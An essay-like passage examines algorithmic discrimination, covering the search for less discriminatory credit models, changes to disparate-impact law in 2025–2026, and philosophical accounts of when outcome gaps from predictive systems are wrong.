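A lender might argue that groups with different repayment rates make some gap unavoidable. Laufer and colleagues show that this is true only of extremely accurate models. Let t be the share of repayers a model approves, f the share of defaulters it approves, and λ the weight the lender puts on the second. The model's usefulness is U = t − λf, and a rule with no gap can match it as long as U is no higher than

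U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (b₁ − b₂).

In this formula, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of repayers and defaulters, and b₁ and b₂ are the groups' repayment rates, where b₁ is the higher rate. For the two invented models above, with λ equal to 1, U* is 1 − (1,000/1,500) × 0.1, or 0.93. Both models score 0.67 (1,300/1,500 − 100/500), which is below U*, so neither mathematically has to have a gap.

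The rule that reaches U* requires perfect knowledge of who will repay, which it uses to refuse some good borrowers in group A. A real lender can't apply it, because the lender has only the applicants' records. Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. This is a poor reason not to search, because they show that a lender with full information could efficiently get very close.

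The most serious difficulty Laufer and colleagues raise is that good results on existing data don't prove an alternative model will work. Someone suing a lender could propose approving everyone in the old data who repaid, and everyone who has applied since. This rule is perfectly accurate on the first set of people and leaves no gap in approval rates between groups in the second, but it is useless for the next applicant. Developers normally catch such rules by testing on data that wasn't used to build the model, but by the time of a lawsuit both sides have seen all the data. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court can't rely on measured performance alone and has to judge whether the alternative would reasonably be expected to work in future.

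Lenders also can't reliably tell in advance which model will discriminate least. Among 100 random forests trained on different samples of the census data, the model that looked fairest was the fairest on new data only 37% of the time. A lender that searches in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later proves less discriminatory, and a court that punished lenders for this would discourage them from searching.

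Lenders also complain that a search could go on forever. Hays and colleagues answer that a lender can stop once the expected benefit of another model is too small to justify its cost. That benefit is the chance that the next model beats the best so far, multiplied by the average improvement when it does. If the models are drawn at random, the 61st has a 1 in 61 chance of beating the first 60. If a better model narrows the gap by one percentage point on average, the expected benefit of the 61st is about 0.016 percentage points.

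In their experiments, too, the gain from each additional model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models. Their method calculates an upper limit on the gain from training more models, which a lender could show to a court. They trained about 4 million models for an estimated $165, though models of a real lender's size would cost far more. The limit covers only repetition of the same training process, so a lender that had exhausted that process might still find a better model by collecting different data or changing the target variable.

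### Whether the search is itself discrimination

To know which model has the smaller gap, a lender needs to know or estimate its applicants' groups. Many lenders fear that using this information to build a model counts as disparate treatment. Black and colleagues found that some lenders withhold group data from their model developers. An engineer told them that developers might learn only that their model had failed and had to change. Another company gave developers a tool that reported a model's disparity but limited how often they could run it, because with 150 tries they could infer demographic information.

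The objection has some force. If a lender replaces Model 1 with Model 2 because of race, 30 people in group A who would have repaid lose their loans. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for throwing out a promotion exam after seeing that white firefighters had done better on it.

Defenders of the search reply that the finished model does not use race as an input and applies one formula to everybody. No applicant had a right to Model 1, since a different random starting point might have led the lender to choose another model. The Ricci decision itself allowed employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair chance. A lender that compares models before using any of them is in much the same position.

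This reply is strongest when the candidate models are equally accurate and the lender uses group data only to choose between them. It is weaker for methods such as adversarial debiasing, which use group data during training, and for a lender that accepts worse predictions to change the racial make-up of its borrowers. The Supreme Court hasn't decided the question for credit models.

### The law in late 2026

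The US government has largely stopped enforcing the rule that gave lenders a reason to search for less discriminatory models. On April 23, 2025, Executive Order 14281 told federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their regulations and enforcement. According to the National Consumer Law Center, the regulation implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act had contained an "effects test" since 1977. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer credit, removed that test in a rule published on April 22, 2026. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The rule took effect on July 21. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate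 impact in August.

The bureau argues that the Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race or sex, and that this phrase doesn't refer to effects. Courts may disagree. Black and colleagues write that courts have consistently read the Act as covering disparate impact. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued over the rule in May (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). They didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group filed a second suit on October 29, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

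KPMG (2026) points out that the rule does not change the Fair Housing Act. That law covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that it allows disparate impact claims. Lenders may still do less to search for less discriminatory models. The people Black and colleagues interviewed said that routine inspections by regulators motivated them more than the risk of lawsuits did. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review."

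In July 2025, Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest's model had used the average default rate at each applicant's college, that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that the company had failed to test its models for such effects.

In December 2025 New Jersey adopted a detailed rule on disparate impact that covers home lending. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on September 3, 2026. The association says the rule makes lenders prove that no less discriminatory method existed, and that the safest way to comply would be to take race into account, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). No judge had ruled on these claims when the suit was filed. Colorado passed a broader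 law in 2024, requiring reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in lending, hiring and other fields, but in 2025 its legislators postponed the law's effective date.

The European Union's AI Act, also passed in 2024, classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their developers will have to check training data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. Under strict conditions, the Act also lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, a use of such data that many American lenders are afraid of.

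## When a difference in outcomes is wrong

The legal tests for lenders allow some gaps between groups and forbid others, so the size of a gap doesn't show whether a lender has wronged anyone. The philosopher Thomsen gives a medical example in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*. A hospital program sorts tumours into malignant and benign. Untreated malignant tumours are fatal, but treatment has severe side effects. If half the tumours in one group are malignant and only a fifth in another, even a perfect program will give the two groups very different results. The hospital could equalise the results only by misdiagnosing people.

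Thomsen makes a similar point about accuracy. Suppose the program is right for 99% of majority patients and 95% of minority patients. If someone could make it more accurate for minority patients without making it worse for the majority, leaving it alone would harm minority patients. But if nobody can, the only way to close the gap is to make the program worse for the majority, which would help no one. Philosophers call this levelling down. Some egalitarians reply that equality makes an outcome better in one respect even when it is worse overall. But they care about how well people's whole lives go, and equal error rates can make those lives less equal.

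### Four accounts of wrongful discrimination

Deborah Hellman, who defended error rates in the COMPAS dispute, argued in 2008 that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, which means treating them as having less moral worth than others. Whether an act demeans someone depends on its meaning in that society and on the power of whoever does it. Nobody has to intend it, so an institution can demean people by using a program. St George's is a clear example, because taking 15 points off for a non-European name ranked applicants lower for their origins. Franglen's hope of making selection fairer doesn't change that. It is harder to explain how a penalty demeans people when hardly anyone knows about it. The account also fits the hospital score poorly, because ranking patients by expected cost carries no obvious message about Black people.

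Benjamin Eidelson argued in 2015 that disrespect is what makes discrimination wrong. One form of disrespect is failing to treat a person as an individual, by ignoring evidence of how her own choices have shaped her life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eidelson allows generalisations even about race and sex if the decision-maker also considers how a person's choices set her apart from the group. Massachusetts alleged that Earnest, the student-loan company, used the average default rate at each applicant's college. This counted strangers' behaviour against her. If Earnest gave that rate too much weight and her own record of paying bills too little, it failed to treat her as an individual. A model has no attitudes, so the disrespect has to come from the people who chose its inputs. Careful, well-meaning builders may show no disrespect, even if their model puts a group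 at a great disadvantage.

On Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's simpler account, discrimination is wrong because it harms people, and a program can harm people without intending to. The hospital score left Black patients without nurses and appointments that a better score would have given them. But the number of places was limited, so a better score would have taken places from other patients. Thomsen, who favours the harm account, discusses a university with 100 places, where better predictions change who gets in but not how many people are refused. However, a bad decision hurts some people more than others. A very sick patient probably loses more by missing a place than a healthier one does, so the score increased the total harm as well as changing who was harmed.

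Lippert-Rasmussen also gives an example that is difficult for this account. An employer in Nazi Germany refuses to hire Jews, and some of them emigrate as a result and survive the Holocaust. The employer discriminates against them, even though the refusal leaves them far better off. One can say that the refusal harms them as job applicants, but then the wrong no longer depends on how their lives go overall.

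Sophia Moreau argued in 2020 that discrimination is wrong when it fails to treat people as equals. It can do this by giving a group a lower social standing, by limiting people's freedom to make important choices without their race or sex counting against them, or by denying them something they need to participate fully in society. None of these requires intent. If Facebook shows a mechanic's job mainly to men because it predicts that women will ignore it, a woman who would have applied loses an option because of an assumption about her sex. Targeting cosmetics advertisements in the same way matters less because the lost option is less important. Nobody is entitled to see every advertisement, so someone still has to decide which options are important enough that withholding them is wrong.

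A person can also lose important options for reasons unrelated to any protected group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical bank whose data happen to include several people named Jamila who defaulted, so its model learns to refuse anyone with that name. Creel and Hellman argue that an arbitrary refusal of this kind isn't a moral concern in itself, but it can become one if every lender uses the same model or data, because someone named Jamila then can't borrow anywhere.

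### Direct discrimination without an intention

In *Three lessons for and from algorithmic discrimination*, Thomsen argues that a program can discriminate directly even if it has no intentions. Thomsen imagines four employers whose programs all reduce women's chances of a job. Two of the employers want that result and two don't. In each pair, one program uses sex as an input, and the other uses facts, such as height, that predict performance only because they are correlated with sex. If intention decided whether discrimination is direct, two identical programs could discriminate in different ways. Thomsen concludes that the inputs decide it, so a program that uses sex discriminates directly whatever its maker wanted. An employer who set out to exclude women has also discriminated directly, by choosing the program.

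Many people think direct discrimination is worse, and European law generally reflects this by letting employers justify only the indirect kind. Thomsen doubts that it is always worse, and compares two scores:

- 100x + 2g, where x is between 0 and 1, and g is 1 for women and 0 for men
- 100x + 5,000z, where z is also between 0 and 1 and tends to be higher for women

The first uses sex directly, but sex changes the score by only 2 points. The second doesn't use sex, yet z can outweigh everything else. Keita and colleagues found a milder version of this in their salary experiment, where stereotypically male wording raised some models' estimates more than a man's name and title did.

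These examples show that indirect discrimination can do more damage than direct discrimination, but not that the two are equally wrong when the damage is the same. Hellman could say that subtracting points for being a woman has a meaning that subtracting them for height lacks. Thomsen accepts that direct discrimination may be more likely to cause this sort of harm, but doesn't regard that harm as part of what makes discrimination direct.

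### The comparison with human decisions

Defenders often argue that critics should compare algorithms with the people they replace. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg and colleagues point out that prejudice can most easily affect decisions when people rely on unstructured judgment. They cite a study of New York courts which found that using predicted risk to choose whom to jail before trial could, in principle, reduce the number of people jailed by 42% with no increase in crime. Most of the people who avoided jail would be Black or Hispanic. The estimate depends on assumptions about what jailed defendants would have done if released. Evidence also suggests that judges can make a disparity worse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Albright found that when an algorithm recommended against cash bail, judges were more likely to overrule it for Black defendants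 than for white ones.

Kleinberg and colleagues add that an algorithm makes it easier to trace a disparity to its cause. An investigator can check whether it came from the outcome the builders chose, the inputs, the training or real differences between applicants. The hospital researchers had enough access to do this, while the people suing Workday are still arguing about what its software did. But Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without safeguards, such as a duty to keep records, discrimination could become even harder to detect.

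But discriminating less than human decision-makers is too low a standard. Thomsen imagines a court whose judges are racially biased and which already uses a program that discriminates less than they do. A company then offers the court another program, which discriminates more than the current one but less than the judges. If doing better than the judges were enough, nobody could object on grounds of discrimination to switching to the worse program. Requiring the best program anyone could build doesn't work either. A court that would have to wait two years for it shouldn't go back to biased judges in the meantime, and in some cases people might discriminate less than the best possible program.

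Thomsen proposes that a program's bad discrimination is a reason not to use it whenever an available alternative discriminates less badly. The program's other benefits might outweigh that reason. The available alternatives depend on who is choosing. A hospital that used Optum's score could look for another product or rely more on its doctors, while Optum could change what the score predicted. Optum therefore had more reason to fix the score than any one hospital had to stop using it.

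Some philosophers think certain decisions must be made by a human, even if a program would be less biased. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Eggert (2025), who argues that machines have no moral duties and can't appreciate the moral side of what they do. The argument doesn't rule out using their scores, because the officials who act on a score do have moral duties. It is strongest when no official will listen to objections from the person being scored.

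### Accurate predictions of real differences

Another defence is that an accurate algorithm only reflects differences that other people created. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, a recent philosophy paper, describes a bank whose algorithm refuses loans to members of an ethnic minority more often than to other applicants. The gap disappears when the bank compares applicants with the same income, assets, education and credit history. The minority is worse off on these measures because of discrimination in schools, housing and work, and its members really are less likely to repay.

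This defence doesn't apply to the hospital score, which accurately predicted the wrong thing. It also fails if the bank could use an equally accurate model with a smaller gap. But it needs an answer when the model predicts the right thing and no such alternative exists.

One answer is Hellman's idea of compounding injustice. If past discrimination made people poor and the bank refuses them for being poor, the bank carries the earlier injustice further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this gives the bank a moral reason to act differently, but not necessarily a decisive one. Eidelson thinks banks should care about the consequences of keeping wealth divided by race, whoever caused the division. Grant (2023) points out that a poor person who would repay has trouble proving it, because lenders look for signs of reliability that poor people often lack.

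*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* objects that contributing to an unjust situation isn't always wrong. Taylor Swift may owe some of her success to unfair advantages, and each ticket she sells increases the resulting inequality, but it isn't wrong for her to sell them. The paper's main example is a program that screens diabetics for eye disease. Human graders catch 90% of serious cases, while the program would catch 97% in minority group M and 100% in everyone else.

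| People referred to a specialist | Human graders | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Group M | 73 | 79 |
| Everyone else | 927 | 1,030 |
| Group M's share | 7.3% | 7.1% |

Group M includes at least 20% of diabetics, but its members attend screening less often, partly because discrimination has pushed them into insecure work. The program widens the gap in referrals even though it finds more serious cases in both groups. The paper concludes that people can reasonably disagree about whether using it is wrong at all. It argues that we should call an algorithm biased in laws, official guidelines and campaigns only if nobody could reasonably deny that using it for everyone is in some way wrong. A program that caught only 89% of cases in group M would count as biased, because doctors who used it would give those patients worse care than they get now.

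The eye example is persuasive, but the bank is different because the people it refuses get no benefit from its accuracy. The proposed rule also favours those who gain from leaving things as they are, because it always selects the least demanding reasonable view. The rule limits what people may publicly demand, so it doesn't show that the bank has done nothing wrong. Accuracy does show that the bank didn't invent the difference in repayment, but the bank can still have a reason not to make that difference worse.

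### Systems that never worked

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that in debates like these, researchers and lawmakers often assume that a system works and move straight on to its ethics. They examined 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a technology's failure reportedly caused harm. Some systems attempted impossible tasks, such as detecting criminality from a face. Others had engineering faults, failed in real use or couldn't do what their sellers claimed. They criticise Barocas and Selbst's 2016 paper, among others, for assuming too much, although Selbst is an author of both papers.

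In 2014, the BBC exposed cheating in English tests that foreign students took in Britain. The testing company, ETS, used voice recognition to find people who had sent someone else to take the test. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office began cancelling visas, though it lacked the expertise to check the results. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. If those rates apply to the tests classified as invalid, between about 340 and 10,000 were classified wrongly.

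Raji and colleagues point out that if a product has no benefits, there is nothing to weigh against its harms. Showing that a product doesn't work can also be easier than proving that it discriminates. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims about a product without showing that the seller meant to deceive or finding a disparity between groups. That power matters more now that the commission has stopped enforcing disparate impact.

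This criticism applies to several of the cases. Amazon's recruiting tool gave almost random results by the end, and Smart Check failed its main requirements in the pilot. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) extends the concern to general-purpose AI, warning that some faults appear only in real use, even when earlier tests were informative.

Checking hiring software only for bias can miss such failures. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) writes that vendors advertise bias audits but, to his knowledge, have never let independent auditors test whether their products predict job performance. Journalists found that Retorio, a program that assesses applicants on video, gave the same video much higher scores after they digitally added a bookshelf or glasses. Narayanan thinks that even a tool that chose people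 at random, and so treated groups equally on average, would demean applicants by making them perform for a machine. He notes that employers mostly use these hiring tools for lower-paid jobs in shops and call centres. AI has improved enormously since Raji and colleagues wrote, but no model can predict job performance from a video that contains no information about it.

The argument is weaker when it covers systems that did what their makers asked. Raji and colleagues count the hospital score as a failure because it misjudged patients' needs, although it predicted cost well. They admit that functionality is hard to define. A seller's specification may not fit the problem, but if a product had to meet everyone's expectations to count as working, most ethical objections would count as malfunctions too. If choosing the wrong target is a malfunction, calling the hospital score broken means that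 its specification was wrong. At St George's, a program that copied the selectors more accurately would have preserved more of their prejudice.

### Decisions that should not rest on prediction

Narayanan asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Jailing people before trial because of what they might do is controversial whatever their race, and critics say it fails to respect them as responsible agents. In *Beyond “Fairness”*, Sabera argues that making risk scores fairer or more accurate doesn't protect a defendant's right to be treated as an individual. Sabera relies on negative retributivism, the view that the state must not punish people more than they deserve. A longer sentence based on a prediction breaks that rule, since nobody deserves punishment for a crime they haven't committed. This objection would apply even to a perfectly balanced score,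 but because it concerns punishment, it doesn't extend to loans or medical care.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make a broader case in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict an individual's future and making a decision about that person based on the prediction. COMPAS, the hospital score and credit models fit this definition. Franglen's program doesn't, because it copied past judgments, and neither does face search, which identifies people instead of predicting what they will do. In a February 2023 draft, they called the whole category presumptively illegitimate and put the burden on developers to show that their tools aren't harmful.

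The draft describes a hypothetical state that replaces its minimum driving age with a model of each applicant's accident risk. The state expects 15% fewer accidents among teenagers while licensing 10% more of them. But wealth and neighbourhood predict accidents, so poorer teenagers are less likely to qualify, and some families move to improve their scores. Because accidents are rare, the developers trained the model on speeding violations instead, and their data included no one under 16, so the model works less well than they hoped. Families can't plan because they don't know when a child will qualify, and teenagers who are turned down can't appeal effectively without knowing why.

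Several of the seven objections that Wang and colleagues raise to such systems are about bad predictions. The data may not match the people the system is used on, the target may be a poor measure of what matters, or the future may be too hard to predict. These objections are weaker against a model that is accurate and balanced. In the journal version, Wang and colleagues make the narrower claim that predictive optimization fails on its own terms.

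At least two of the seven objections apply even to accurate predictions. People still need a way to challenge decisions, and providing one reduces the savings from automation. An accurate prediction also doesn't show what to do. Someone who expects rain should take an umbrella, but a court that expects a defendant to miss a hearing could jail him or arrange transport, and the risk score doesn't show which would work better. Wang and colleagues say they found no real problem as simple as deciding whether to take an umbrella.

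The driving example also supports a different objection to individual prediction. A minimum driving age is a crude prediction too, but everyone can plan around it and nearly everyone eventually reaches it. Airports screen every passenger's bags, although some passengers are much less likely than others to carry a weapon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses airport screening to show that fairness sometimes requires ignoring real differences in risk.

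A hospital with too few places can treat everyone alike in this way only by lottery or queue, and either would leave some of the sickest patients without help, so predicting who needs care seems legitimate. Putting the burden of proof on the developer would still have been useful, because Optum would have had to show that its score identified the patients who needed the programme most.
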